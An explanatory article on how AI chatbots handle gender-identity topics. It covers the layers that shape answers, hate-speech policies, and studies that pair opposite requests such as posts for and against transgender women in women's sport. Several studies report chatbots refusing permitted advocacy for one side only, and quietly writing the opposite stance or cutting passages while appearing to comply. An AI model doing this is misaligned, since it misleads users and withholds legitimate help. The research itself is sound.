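# Chatbot content policies on gender and identity: what AI companies refuse, redirect or reword, and who decides

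## How developers set what a chatbot will say on contested subjects

The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, run on large language models, which produce text by predicting one likely word after another. Their developers have to decide how the chatbots will treat subjects on which the public disagrees. If a developer does nothing, the patterns in the model's training text determine its answers.

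Gender identity, a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both or neither, is one such subject. A transgender woman is someone registered as male at birth who identifies as a woman. People disagree over how law, medicine, schools and sport should treat transgender people. Some users complain that chatbots suppress conservative or gender-critical views. Gender-critical people hold that sex is biological and fixed, and that it should take priority over gender identity in law and in some social settings. Other users complain that chatbots block or distort speech by and about lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and queer (LGBTQ) people.

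Much of the argument is about the default, which is what a chatbot does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything different. A developer can shape an answer at several layers, some far more visible to outsiders than others. The request "Write a post arguing that transgender women should not compete in women's sport" illustrates how these layers work.

### From training data to the finished answer

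The developer first trains a model on a vast body of text, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Choosing that text is the earliest point of control. If it includes many opinion columns, court rulings and federation rules from both camps, the model has the material to write the sports post well. If one camp's writing is scarce, the model will probably argue that camp's case weakly and tend to use the more common vocabulary, whichever side the user asked for.

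Outsiders can see almost nothing of the data used to train chatbots. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), who reviewed eight developers for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, found that none disclosed its training data in a meaningful way. They looked for named sites, databases or suppliers, and did not count phrases like "licensed sources". Meta and the Chinese firms Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download their models' weights, but nobody can work out a list of sources from the weights.

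After this stage, a model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, the developer trains it further on selected examples and then on ratings. Raters, who may be people or another AI model working from written guidance, score the model's draft answers, and the training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. For the sports post, a rater might compare a draft that only makes the argument with one that also adds a paragraph of objections. If raters keep preferring the added paragraph across many contested subjects, the model will start adding one even in answers to requests that nobody rated.

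Some developers publish behaviour specifications, which are written accounts of how their models should respond. The main examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and both address political neutrality. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* is shorter and lists things that Gemini should not produce. Readers can learn from these documents what a company is aiming for, but not how well the training achieved it. Companies also rarely disclose in detail what they tell the people who rate their models' answers. An early exception came in February 2023, when OpenAI outlined its rules for ChatGPT's human reviewers. According to an article on TechYes from that month, the content ChatGPT should not produce included hate speech, harassment and bullying.

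Other guidance stays internal until somebody leaks it. Reuters obtained a Meta document in 2025 that barred the company's bots from using hate speech but, according to Event Frontier's account of the report, made an exception for statements demeaning people on the basis of protected characteristics. A general public ban on hate speech would not have revealed that exception. In Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company was revising the document.

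The system prompt, which comes next, is a set of instructions that the developer or the deploying business places before the conversation. It can be changed without retraining the model. A general-purpose app might write the sports post, while a school's homework helper running on the same model might decline because its operator has written "do not take sides on political topics". The pupil sees the answer but usually not the instruction. Some developers publish the prompts for their own apps, but businesses that build on a model seldom do.

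Developers also use moderation filters, separate programs that score or block a model's input or output. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, for example, returns scores for categories such as violence, hate, harassment and self-harm. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) used earlier research to reconstruct how ChatGPT combines its model with this endpoint. On their account, the system runs both the user's message and the model's draft through the endpoint, and the user sees the draft only if nothing is flagged. The model could therefore write the whole sports post and the user could still receive none of it, if the filter scored its sentences about transgender women as hateful.

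Filters sometimes misjudge harmless text about identity, and developers allow for error. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that running into one of the company's real-time blocks does not by itself mean a user broke the rules. *Mistral launches customizable content moderation API* (Gülen, 2024) reports that Mistral AI, a French developer, built its filter from a small language model that sorts text into nine types, one of them hate and discrimination. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company also uses blocklists, reasoning models and human reviewers to find violations. Outsiders can test a filter with their own sentences only if the company offers it as a public service.

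Finally, developers can set different rules for particular users and customers. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* mentions filtering additional content for teenagers, so a fifteen-year-old and an adult might get different versions of the sports post. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allows the company to grant exceptions to approved partners, and Anthropic may write contracts with government customers that adjust its restrictions. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) does not apply to the company's open models or to products running on a customer's own machines.

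What a chatbot will say also depends on the country. xAI now publishes Grok's rules under the name SpaceXSI, and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids generating content that is illegal in the relevant jurisdiction. The law of a developer's home country can also affect a model's answers abroad. Dai and colleagues asked several models to repeat Wikipedia pages and found that DeepSeek's refused 30.9 per cent of those on subjects sensitive in China, in English and Chinese alike, while OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 0.4 per cent.

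Unlike these other methods, a usage policy, the public document that tells customers what they may not use a model for, does not directly change what the model writes. Its categories guide the people who build filters and write instructions for raters, and the company can suspend accounts that break the policy. For the sports post, purpose may matter more than content. OpenAI bans political campaigning and lobbying, so a user could presumably put the post on a personal page but could not request it for a ballot campaign. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a change meant to leave room for legitimate political discourse. Anthropic's current rules target deceptive campaigns and election misinformation but do not ban campaigning itself.

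Outsiders mostly study chatbots' answers because they cannot see many of the layers that shape them. Dai and colleagues fed the models 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social topics every two weeks. In early September 2025 GPT-5, which had refused none of the abortion pages, began refusing 20 per cent of them. OpenAI had announced no change, and the researchers could only speculate about the cause. Results also varied when the same page was sent repeatedly. The older GPT-4.1 had previously repeated a page on anti-abortion movements, but when the researchers sent it another hundred times, the model refused 75 times. One screenshot of a chatbot declining the sports post is therefore weak evidence of a rule against it. Even a consistent pattern does not show which layer is responsible, because a trained habit, a hidden instruction and a teenage account setting can all produce the same reply.

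### Refusal, redirection and reframing

A chatbot can depart from a request by refusing, redirecting or rewording, and the differences matter when counting how often it does so.

In a refusal, the chatbot openly declines all or part of a request. Asked for the sports post, it might reply that it cannot write one-sided content on this subject and offer an overview of the debate. This is still a refusal, because the user knows that the chatbot turned down the original request. Dai and colleagues recorded such a case when GPT-5 declined to repeat Wikipedia's page on ethnic stereotypes, citing its derogatory content, and supplied a neutral summary. Some studies call refusal "hard moderation".

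When a chatbot redirects a request, it writes text that takes a different position from the one requested and doesn't tell the user. For example, a user asks for a post against transgender women competing in women's sport and receives one about why sport should welcome everyone. Someone who already holds the requested view will notice the change at once, but a student trying to learn the argument might not.

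A chatbot reframes a request when it answers but changes the terms, adds warnings or shifts the emphasis. For example, it might write a requested post in favor of a restriction but open with a caution about harm to transgender people, replace the user's "biological males" with "transgender women", or spend half the post on the other side's case. Redirection and reframing both count as soft moderation.

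The boundaries are not sharp. Correcting a false statistic that a user wants in a post weakens the argument, but few people would call the correction censorship. A post with enough counter-argument no longer argues for the requested side, so heavy reframing becomes hard to distinguish from redirection.

Soft moderation is harder to measure than outright refusal, which limits how far falling refusal rates can be trusted. In the Wikipedia exercise, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of pages and GPT-5 only 1.2 per cent. OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to replace many outright refusals with "safe completions", answers that help as far as the company considers safe. Dai and colleagues observed models quietly substituting or cutting passages while appearing to comply, a practice they call deceptive. They left those cases out of the refusal rate. The argument for the practice is that partial help is better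 than none, and in the user research they cite, people prefer explanations and alternatives to a plain refusal. But that research covers refusals that users can recognise, so it gives little support to changes they are not told about.

### How usage policies treat hate and protected groups

Whether the sports post is an ordinary opinion or hateful content depends partly on how a company defines hate. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues compared the rules that eight firms had in force in May and June 2025, using questions that a United Nations expert on free expression had drawn up for internet companies. The questions concern which groups a rule protects, what harm justifies it, what content it covers, and whether any users, such as journalists, are exempt.

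Most firms did badly. Only Mistral AI gave a closed list of protected groups. xAI had no hate-speech policy to assess, and the other firms either named no groups or, like Anthropic, ended with an open phrase that could cover almost anything. No firm gave a clear reason for its restriction. DeepSeek, for example, prohibited "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar" content without explanation.

Several companies have since rewritten their rules. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, gives 12 November 2026 as the effective date of Anthropic's. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has the oldest wording still in force among the policies of the large Western developers below.

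| Company | Current version | Rule on hate | Groups listed | Gender identity named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Bans "hate-based violence", threats and harassment; no general clause on hate | None | No |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Bans inciting or promoting "hateful behavior" and discriminatory practices | Race, ethnicity, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, caste, disability | No |
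| Google | December 2024 | Bans "hatred or hate speech", without a definition | None | No |
| Mistral AI | November 2025 | Bans promoting hate, discrimination or harassment | Race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status, caste | No |
| SpaceXSI (Grok) | August 2026 | None | None | No |

None of the five names gender identity. Anthropic and Mistral AI list "gender", which many readers will take to cover transgender people. A gender-critical reader may take it to mean sex, in which case it protects women as a sex but leaves out gender identity. Neither company defines the term in its policy, so either reading is possible.

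The contrast between open and closed lists has also narrowed. Anthropic has dropped the phrase "or any other identifying trait", which ended its list in June 2024, though the word "including" before the list still suggests that other attributes could count. Mistral AI's list is closed, but its *Additional Terms* require customers to report content inciting hatred over several named traits "or similar characteristics", which could include gender identity. Google's guidelines for Gemini rule out statements that dehumanise people or advocate discrimination against them over a "legally protected characteristic", a term whose meaning can vary by country.

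One defence of vague rules is that a company that publishes an exhaustive list will leave some group out, and people who want to abuse that group will notice. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues object that vague rules leave users unable to tell what is allowed, and they suspect that companies worried about their reputations will ban more than they need to. They used as their standard the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which obliges states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred when it amounts to incitement. The treaty does not bind companies, and this obligation does not mention gender, so every company that lists gender has gone beyond the treaty's minimum, though how far beyond is an open question.

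The rules do not clearly allow or forbid the sports post. SpaceXSI has no relevant clause. X, the social network where Grok also posts, is stricter. The Daily Beast's *X Suspends Its Own Chatbot After Grok Spews Hate Speech Again* quotes its separate ban on attacking people over traits such as race and gender. Nothing in OpenAI's list plainly covers a civil argument about eligibility. At Anthropic and Mistral AI, the answer depends on whether keeping transgender women out of women's events is a "discriminatory" practice based on gender, which is largely what the two sides dispute. The wording is also a poor guide to how chatbots behave. Mistral AI's model was among the most willing to answer in the reviewers' own tests on contested subjects.

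### Facts, values and the words themselves

People in disputes over gender identity disagree about facts, values, and what to call the people and things under discussion. In many other political disputes, the sides at least share a vocabulary. For example, people who want higher taxes and people who want lower ones both call them taxes.

The debate over who can compete in women's sport involves both facts and values. The factual dispute is over how much of the physical advantage from male puberty remains after someone lowers their testosterone, and whether studies of non-athletes apply to elite competitors. People who accept the same study may still disagree because one puts fairness and safety for female competitors first, while another gives more weight to inclusion and to sparing athletes intrusive checks.

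Disagreement over transgender women in women's events rests on the meaning of "woman", which can refer to an adult of the female sex or include anyone whose gender identity is that of a woman. Keeping transgender women out is the purpose of a sex category under the first meaning, but it excludes some women from a competition for women under the second. The same division affects other terms, such as the choice between "sex assigned at birth" and "biological sex", or between "gender-affirming care" and "sex-change treatment". Some people consider "cisgender", meaning not transgender, a plain descriptive term, while others consider it an unwanted label. Supporters of the gender-critical position generally accept that name for it, while opponents often call it anti-trans.

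On gender identity, a chatbot's developer has no safe choice of words. Suppose a user asks for a post against "men in women's sport". If the chatbot keeps the phrase, it misgenders the athletes by referring to them as a gender other than the one they identify with. If it writes "transgender women", the user may complain that it abandoned the post's central premise, that these athletes are male. A longer description, such as "people registered male at birth who identify as women", avoids some of the trouble, but it is clumsy in a short post and still replaces the user's words.

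Researchers who study these rules also have difficulty finding neutral terms. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) use "soft" hate speech to mean speech that is controversial and may cause pain to a community but is not meant to harm and does not count as incitement under international human rights law. One of their examples is the argument that transgender women should not take part in women's tournaments. Although they defend people's freedom to request such arguments, a gender-critical campaigner would still reject the word "hate", and a transgender athlete might well object to "soft".

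## Testing both sides of the transgender athletes question

In November 2023 Gays Against Groomers, a US group that campaigns against gender-affirming care for minors, asked ChatGPT for a tweet condemning that care. ChatGPT refused, but wrote one supporting it. The group posted a screenshot and called the difference "shameful", The Advocate reported. According to PinkNews' *Gays Against Groomers fuming ChatGPT refused to write anti-trans statements* (2023), ChatGPT said it could not create content that "promotes harm or goes against ethical principles", and added that such care improves the well-being of transgender people. Supporters and opponents of the care disagree about how strong the evidence for that benefit is in minors, so ChatGPT took a side on the facts as well as refusing the request.

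The group had in effect run a crude paired-prompt test, which compares responses to matching requests for opposite sides of an issue. Two months later, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama ran a fuller one.

### Five chatbots and two Facebook posts

On 8 and 10 January 2024, they sent the same 28 prompts, once each, to six free web chatbots. They then dropped Coral, made by the Canadian firm Cohere, because its replies were often muddled or argued the opposite of what the prompt had asked. Researchers now count arguing the opposite as a form of moderation, so dropping Coral may have removed relevant evidence. The remaining five were ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5), Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude 2, Inflection's Pi and a chatbot from the Israeli firm AI21 Labs.

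Ten of the prompts took the form "Some people argue X. What are their arguments?" The other eighteen, arranged in opposing pairs, each asked for a Facebook post defending a position. The subjects included abortion, the origin of Covid-19, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and transgender women in women's professional tournaments. On average, the chatbots gave the requested arguments 94 per cent of the time but wrote only 39 per cent of the posts.

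Gemini, ChatGPT, Pi and the AI21 chatbot all wrote a post saying that transgender women should be allowed to compete, and all refused to write one saying that they should not. The AI21 result is the most striking because that chatbot wrote sixteen of the eighteen posts, refusing only the one against allowing transgender women to compete and one in favour of banning abortion. Claude 2 refused all eighteen, so its equal treatment of the two sides is no evidence of how Anthropic regarded gender.

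The same four chatbots were one-sided on abortion too, writing a post against a ban but refusing to write one in favor. Three of them would argue that Covid-19 had not leaked from a Chinese laboratory but would not argue that it had. Responses on other subjects were more balanced. ChatGPT wrote for and against quotas for women in positions of power, and for and against blaming Europe's colonial past for present-day inequality. Its one-sidedness was therefore not due to a general reluctance to argue conservative positions.

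The view the chatbots would not put into a post was also common. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama cite a 2023 Gallup poll in which 69 per cent of Americans said transgender athletes should play only on teams that match their birth gender, while 26 per cent disagreed. The poll makes it hard to defend the refusals as a way of keeping out fringe opinion, but it does not prove the post harmless, because a majority can want something unfair to a minority.

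The researchers ran all 28 prompts through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which flagged one. ChatGPT had refused eight, so a filter on incoming messages can't explain most of the refusals. It is more likely that the model learned to refuse these prompts in training.

Pi's answer to an "arguments" prompt is a good example of reframing. Asked why some people think transgender people should not take part in professional women's tournaments, Pi wrote 55 words on the requested arguments and 92 arguing against them. It began by saying that the arguments usually rest on inaccurate information, then gave two nearly identical ones: that transgender women have a physical advantage, and that their inclusion is unfair to other women. Finally, it asserted that research had found the difference too small to matter, which is the point in dispute.

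The researchers scored this reply as acceptable because it contained the requested arguments, even though it gave only two sentences to the case for the restriction. They noted that such replies were frequent, so a stricter scorer would have reported a figure well below 94 per cent.

A company could reasonably treat posts more strictly than arguments, because a Facebook post is ready to publish and the company may not want to make divisive material easier to produce in bulk. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama accept this as a reason, but they think stricter treatment limits users' autonomy too much and shuts out people whose views are widely held. They add that a chatbot's reply reaches only the person who asked for it. Facebook has its own rules, which forbid attacks on people over traits including gender identity but permit criticism of concepts and institutions, and the researchers believe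 that most of their posts could have been written within those rules. They think limits on hate speech mostly belong at the point of publication. This argument is stronger for a user writing one post than for someone generating thousands, since a social network may not catch them all.

That spring, two Gizmodo journalists, Zeff and Germain, put twenty questions to five consumer chatbots for *We Tested AI Censorship*, without pairing each question with an opposing one. Gemini refused ten. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI refused the same three, none of them about gender, and Grok refused none. All five equivocated on "How many genders are there?" Without an opposing request for comparison, we can't tell whether they were evading the question or replying fairly to one whose central word people use in different senses.

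### Fewer refusals by 2025

The Future of Free Speech repeated its exercise in April 2025 and found some models more open than before. Mchangama went further, telling Big Think that most of them had become less restrictive.

Between 26 August and 10 September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ran a larger test, sending 64 prompts to each of eight models. They again separated requests for arguments from requests for Facebook posts. The figures below are the percentages of requests each model accepted.

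| Model | Arguments (24 prompts) | Facebook posts (40 prompts) | All | Same company, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | not tested |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 100 | 93 | 95 | not tested |
| Mistral AI, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100 | 93 | 95 | not tested |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 85 | 91 | 46 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 100 | 68 | 80 | 71 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79 | 80 | 80 | not tested |
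| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 58 | 73 | 36 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-235B-A22B | 75 | 40 | 53 | not tested |

Transgender athletes in women's tournaments were again among the subjects tested, but the researchers report results by model and type of request, not by subject. Grok 4 accepted every request, so it must have written whatever posts they requested on either side. Six of the models answered every "arguments" prompt, and the other two, both Chinese, refused such prompts only on subjects sensitive in China, such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen massacre. All eight were therefore willing to explain the arguments about transgender athletes.

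The results for the posts are less clear. Llama 4 and Mistral Medium 3.1 each refused three of the forty, Gemini six, GPT-5 thirteen and Claude seventeen. Any model's refusals could include the post against transgender women's participation, so the totals don't show whether the 2024 pattern, in which four chatbots would write only in favor of inclusion, had disappeared or become less common.

The comparison between years also needs care because the method changed. In 2024 the researchers typed 28 prompts into free chatbots. In 2025 they used a program to send 64 prompts to the default models for paying users, where a company sold subscriptions. Many of these prompts covered new subjects, such as Marine Le Pen's ban from the French presidential election. OpenAI's rise from 71 to 80 per cent could easily come from the change of questions. Anthropic's rise is harder to explain this way, since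 Claude went from writing none of the posts to writing more than half.

An answer with counter-arguments still counted as accepted if it dealt with the substance of the request, so a reply like Pi's would probably have passed in 2025 too. An answer that contradicted the request counted as a refusal, so the table does not distinguish a chatbot that declines from one that writes the opposite without saying so.

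### Models that write the opposite post

Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University measured that second behaviour in *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, their chapter of the 2025 report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. To avoid choosing the questions themselves, they collected headlines from thirty American and international outlets with large US audiences, from Breitbart and Fox News to the Guardian and the *New York Times*. They drew fifty at random from the first nineteen days of June 2025 and used AI models to turn them into 264 opinion questions.

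They then tested GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. For every question, each model had to write an answer arguing yes, an answer arguing no, and a social media post for each side. That made 1,056 responses per model. GPT-4o classified each response as yes, no or unclear. If the classification was the opposite of the side requested, the researchers counted the response as redirected.

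None of the models refused anything, even when given 21 questions from headlines that OpenAI's moderation endpoint had flagged as harassment, 16 of them on LGBT subjects. In direct answers, every model took the requested side more than 90 per cent of the time. But when Greene and Shapiro asked for a post arguing no, GPT-4o and DeepSeek each wrote one arguing yes 22 per cent of the time. When asked for a post arguing yes, GPT-4o argued no 11 per cent of the time and DeepSeek 13 per cent. Gemini and Grok reversed the requested position in only 2 to 6 per cent of posts.

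The think tank The Future of Free Speech has been inconsistent about how serious this is. The summary of its *That Violates My Policies* describes "modest evidence" of soft moderation, while its press release, *New Report* (2025), calls "stance-flipping" "common". Each description fits part of the data, since stance-flipping was common in two models' posts and rare nearly everywhere else.

On LGBT subjects, the percentages of reversed posts were as follows.

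| Model | Post requested: yes | Post requested: no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27 | 13 |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 | 0 |

LGBT issues and the Jeffrey Epstein case were the only two subjects on which all four models redirected "yes" posts at a notable rate. This doesn't reliably show that chatbots suppress conservative opinion on gender, or that they suppress LGBT opinion, because a "yes" can be friendly or hostile depending on the question. The researchers had told the models to write questions that took each headline's premise for granted, so a hostile headline would tend to produce a hostile question.

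In the reported examples, the models had to write posts suggesting that people should feel ashamed of being bisexual, and some wrote posts that took the other side. A model that won't write such a post is declining to demean a group, which is very different from withholding an argument about who may compete in a race. The percentages also fit a base of only about fifteen questions, so 13 per cent would be two posts and GPT-4o's 33 per cent would be five. The table gives no separate result for transgender athletes.

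Even so, quietly reversing a post's meaning is a poor way to refuse a request for an insult, because someone who schedules a batch of posts without reading them closely could publish the opposite of what they meant.

It is also unclear how much of the redirection was moderation. Greene and Shapiro argue that large commercial models probably learn from similar data, so differences between them point to the companies' design choices. That is plausible for DeepSeek, which would not write that China was destabilising the Middle East. But some reversals may have been misunderstandings. One question was whether suspending a professor for online comments about Gaza would infringe academic freedom. A "negative" post should have said that it would not, but GPT-4o defended academic freedom. A model that took "negative" to mean negative about the suspension would have written much the same thing. GPT-4o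 reversed "no" posts at the highest rate on free speech, four of five, and it is hard to believe that OpenAI set out to prevent people from arguing against free speech.

### Half a million responses

SpeechMap, an open project run by a developer who uses the name xlr8harder, works on a much larger scale. It asks models to write contentious material and publishes all the responses. A second AI model judges each response as complete, evasive or denied, and the tested model's score is the percentage judged complete.

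Some of the prompts come in pairs with one element swapped. AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All* reported an early pair on gender roles. Models complied 61 per cent of the time when asked to argue for traditional roles, and 92.6 per cent of the time when asked to make the same argument with the sexes reversed. The pair concerns the roles of men and women rather than gender identity, but the results cover the 34 models then in the project, which makes the gap much harder to dismiss as an accident than a single screenshot would be.

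By 2026 SpeechMap held 569,000 responses from 269 models. An update that year ranked Mistral AI first among developers, xAI second, Google DeepMind third and Anthropic twentieth. xAI fell because its Grok 4.20 scored 98.2 per cent when it reasoned step by step before answering, but 62.6 per cent when it did not. SpeechMap's explanation is that training a model to reason can shift its other behaviour unless the developer watches for it.

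These scores measure a model's willingness to comply, not whether it treats both sides equally. Claude 2 would have scored badly in January 2024 because it refused every post, although it treated both sides alike. The AI21 chatbot would have scored well even though it wrote for only one side on transgender athletes. Xlr8harder also says that many of the prompts are deliberately offensive or immoral and that 100 per cent is not the goal. Anthropic's low position is therefore evidence of caution, but it is evidence of political slant only if its refusals fall mainly on one side.

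### How far to trust a paired test

The best-known result in this field is that chatbots would argue for transgender women's inclusion in women's sport but not against it. This result is based on ten replies, as Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama sent two prompts to five chatbots, once each. Models vary from one attempt to the next, as Dai and colleagues found with their Wikipedia pages. If four chatbots each wrote only one of the two posts, and chance alone decided which, all four posts would still argue the same side one time in eight. The matching split on abortion makes chance a much weaker explanation, but measuring the size of the imbalance would require repeated requests.

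Small samples also make the rankings less certain. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were seven percentage points apart in the 2025 test, a difference of four prompts out of 64. Greene and Shapiro had far more material, but often only five or ten questions per subject. Both 2025 studies used only English prompts and looked only at a model's first reply. A chatbot that refuses at first may comply when the user explains why they want the post.

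Researchers usually reach models through an application programming interface (API), a connection for developers that bypasses the consumer app and any instructions or filters it adds. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues typed twelve of their prompts into each model's chat interface to check whether this mattered and found no significant difference. But other evidence suggests that the surrounding software can matter a great deal. AIM Research reported that an extra filter on Microsoft's Azure service blocked nearly 60 per cent of SpeechMap's prompts, regardless of how the model would have responded. SpeechMap also found that xAI had sharply raised a Grok model's score just by changing the system prompt.

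AI judges are a further source of error. Greene and Shapiro used GPT-4o to judge the posts, including its own, and found it 89 per cent accurate when checked against human coders. Its 11 per cent error rate is larger than most of the redirection rates they measured. But it can't easily explain why two models redirected 22 per cent of the time and the others 3 to 6 per cent, since the same judge read them all.

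SpeechMap also used GPT-4o as its judge, then replaced it with xAI's cheaper Grok-4.1-fast. In a trial on sample responses, most candidate judges had agreed with GPT-4o a little less than 80 per cent of the time. Across the full collection, the switch changed about 31,000 judgments, or 5 per cent, and the overall share of complete responses barely moved. But nearly all of the changed judgments moved a response into or out of the "evasive" category. AI judges mostly agree on whether a model refused, but they are much less consistent on whether it evaded the question, which is the judgment needed to detect soft moderation. The switch also lowered Anthropic's score from 42.9 to 39.3, although its models' responses were the same.

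More careful counting would not settle whether the two requests in a pair are equivalent. One post about transgender athletes argues for admitting a group of people, and the other argues for keeping them out. Someone who thinks exclusion is the greater harm will see a good reason to treat the posts differently. A gender-critical person will reply that admission also harms the female athletes who lose places, and that treating only the second post as harmful assumes the answer to the dispute. A tester could soften the contrast by asking for one post that says sports bodies should decide eligibility by sex and another that says they should decide it by gender identity, so that both propose a rule. If a model still wrote only one of them, it would be harder to blame the phrasing.

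Swapping a single word has its own problems. People campaign for traditional gender roles, and some women have had those roles forced on them. Few people campaign for the reverse, so a model may treat it as a thought experiment, which could explain part of SpeechMap's thirty-point gap. Its prompts about outlawing religions have a similar problem. AIM Research reports that models argued for banning Judaism 10.5 per cent of the time and Christianity 27.4 per cent. A history of persecution could be a reason for this unequal treatment.

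Researchers can match prompts more closely when they keep the task the same and change only the setting. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, did this for political criticism. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that models refused 14 per cent of requests for critical flyers and poems about countries with permissive speech rules, and 34 per cent when the countries had restrictive rules. Few prompts about gender identity can be matched this closely, because the two sides want different things and describe them in different words.

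When the evidence strongly favours one side of a factual question, a chatbot shouldn't present both sides as equally well supported, because that misleads the user. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues think it reasonable for a model to answer direct questions with the most reliable information available. They apply a looser standard when the user asks for a post that argues a position, since the user then knows that the result is advocacy. By those standards, a chatbot could answer from the evidence when someone asks whether transgender women keep a physical advantage, and still write a campaigner's post for either side. OpenAI and Anthropic have to make similar choices when they test their models for political neutrality.

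A model can also write both posts but favour one by giving it better arguments or a warmer tone. Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2025), in *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, gave two popular models questions about transgender identity from Quora and read the replies closely, drawing on their own knowledge of transgender communities. The models tended to be supportive even when the question was hostile. The anti-trans sentiment the researchers did find was often subtle, and a count of answers and refusals would have missed it. A gender-critical reader would probably have marked different passages as slanted.

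## Safety filters that block LGBTQ content

A moderation filter can block harmless text about LGBTQ people even if nobody at the company intended this. Developers train many filters on text that people have labelled as acceptable or abusive. Words such as "gay" and "trans" appear in a lot of the abuse, so the word alone can raise a message's abuse score. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which filters often flagged even statements like "I'm gay".

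### How identity words raise a score

Suppose a developer trains a simple filter on comments from internet forums. One comment in ten is abusive, but among comments containing "gay" it is six in ten, because people on these forums so often use the word as an insult. The trained filter estimates how likely each new message is to be abusive, as a score between 0 and 1. The word "gay" raises the score wherever it appears. The developer picks a threshold, and the filter blocks every message that scores above it.

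The messages and scores below are invented.

| Message | Score | Abusive? |
|---|---|---|
| A threat containing a slur | 0.95 | Yes |
| "Gay people should be driven out of this town" | 0.80 | Yes |
| "I'm gay and I'm bringing my husband to dinner" | 0.65 | No |
| "The transgender support group meets on Tuesday" | 0.60 | No |
| "You know what his sort do to children" | 0.55 | Yes |
| "Dinner is at seven" | 0.05 | No |

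At a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks all three abusive messages, but also the dinner plan and the support group's notice. Raising it to 0.7 lets those two through, along with the insinuation about children. At 0.9, the filter blocks only the threat. No threshold sorts all six messages correctly, because the dinner plan and the notice score higher than the insinuation, which names no group. To do better, the developer has to change the scores, perhaps by adding many ordinary sentences about gay and transgender people to the training data, or by using a larger model that uses more context.

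Harmless messages may also far outnumber abusive ones, so a filter with a small error rate can block many of them. For example, a filter might receive 10,000 harmless messages about LGBTQ subjects and 100 abusive ones. If it catches 90 per cent of the abusive messages and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones, it will block 90 abusive messages and 200 harmless ones.

Developers still have good reasons to filter. Proebsting and colleagues, who study wrongly blocked speech, accept that filters are necessary because language models are known to produce violent, sexual and hateful text. They also acknowledge the concern that weak moderation on social media can drive marginalised users away.

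Filters can harm LGBTQ people by blocking too much or too little. GLAAD, a US group that campaigns for fair treatment of LGBTQ people in the media, published a report on AI, *Build for Everyone*, in June 2026. According to Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026), GLAAD's chief executive, Sarah Kate Ellis, warned of harm both when AI systems treat LGBTQ lives as fringe and when they fail to catch disinformation. The report recommends that companies keep updating their training data as hateful language changes. A filter that wasn't trained on a new slur will probably miss it, but one trained on many examples of new abuse may also start to flag the people targeted by that abuse, unless the training data also includes their ordinary speech.

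### Audits of moderation tools

Proebsting and colleagues tested five moderation tools: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Google Cloud's service, Perspective (from Jigsaw, a sister company of Google), a version of Llama Guard hosted by OctoAI, and a tool based on Anthropic's technology. They used seven sets of text, including short online posts and longer material about films and television, and tagged passages about any of nine identity groups.

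They counted only mistakes on text that a filter should have let through. For each group, they worked out the share of acceptable text about that group that a tool wrongly flagged, known as the false positive rate. They then divided it by the tool's false positive rate on the whole dataset:

speech suppression = false positive rate for the group ÷ false positive rate overall

If a tool wrongly flags 3 per cent of all acceptable text but 6 per cent of acceptable text about LGBT people, dividing the second rate by the first gives 2. A result of 1 means that text about the group is wrongly flagged no more often than average. Researchers can use this ratio to compare strict tools with lenient ones, but it doesn't count abuse that the tools miss. A company could lower its false positive rate simply by blocking less of everything.

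Mentions of seven of the nine groups were wrongly flagged more often than average, with slight variation between tools. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. The seven included men and white people as well as LGBT people, so the filters did not penalise only minorities.

The tools tended to flag text about disability as self-harm and text about non-Christian religions as hate. They wrongly flagged text about both LGBT and straight people as sexual, so part of the problem may be that filters overreact to any mention of relationships or attraction.

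The tools made fewer of these mistakes on longer creative writing than on short posts, which is encouraging for people who use chatbots to write stories. A long passage gives a filter more context than a single sentence does.

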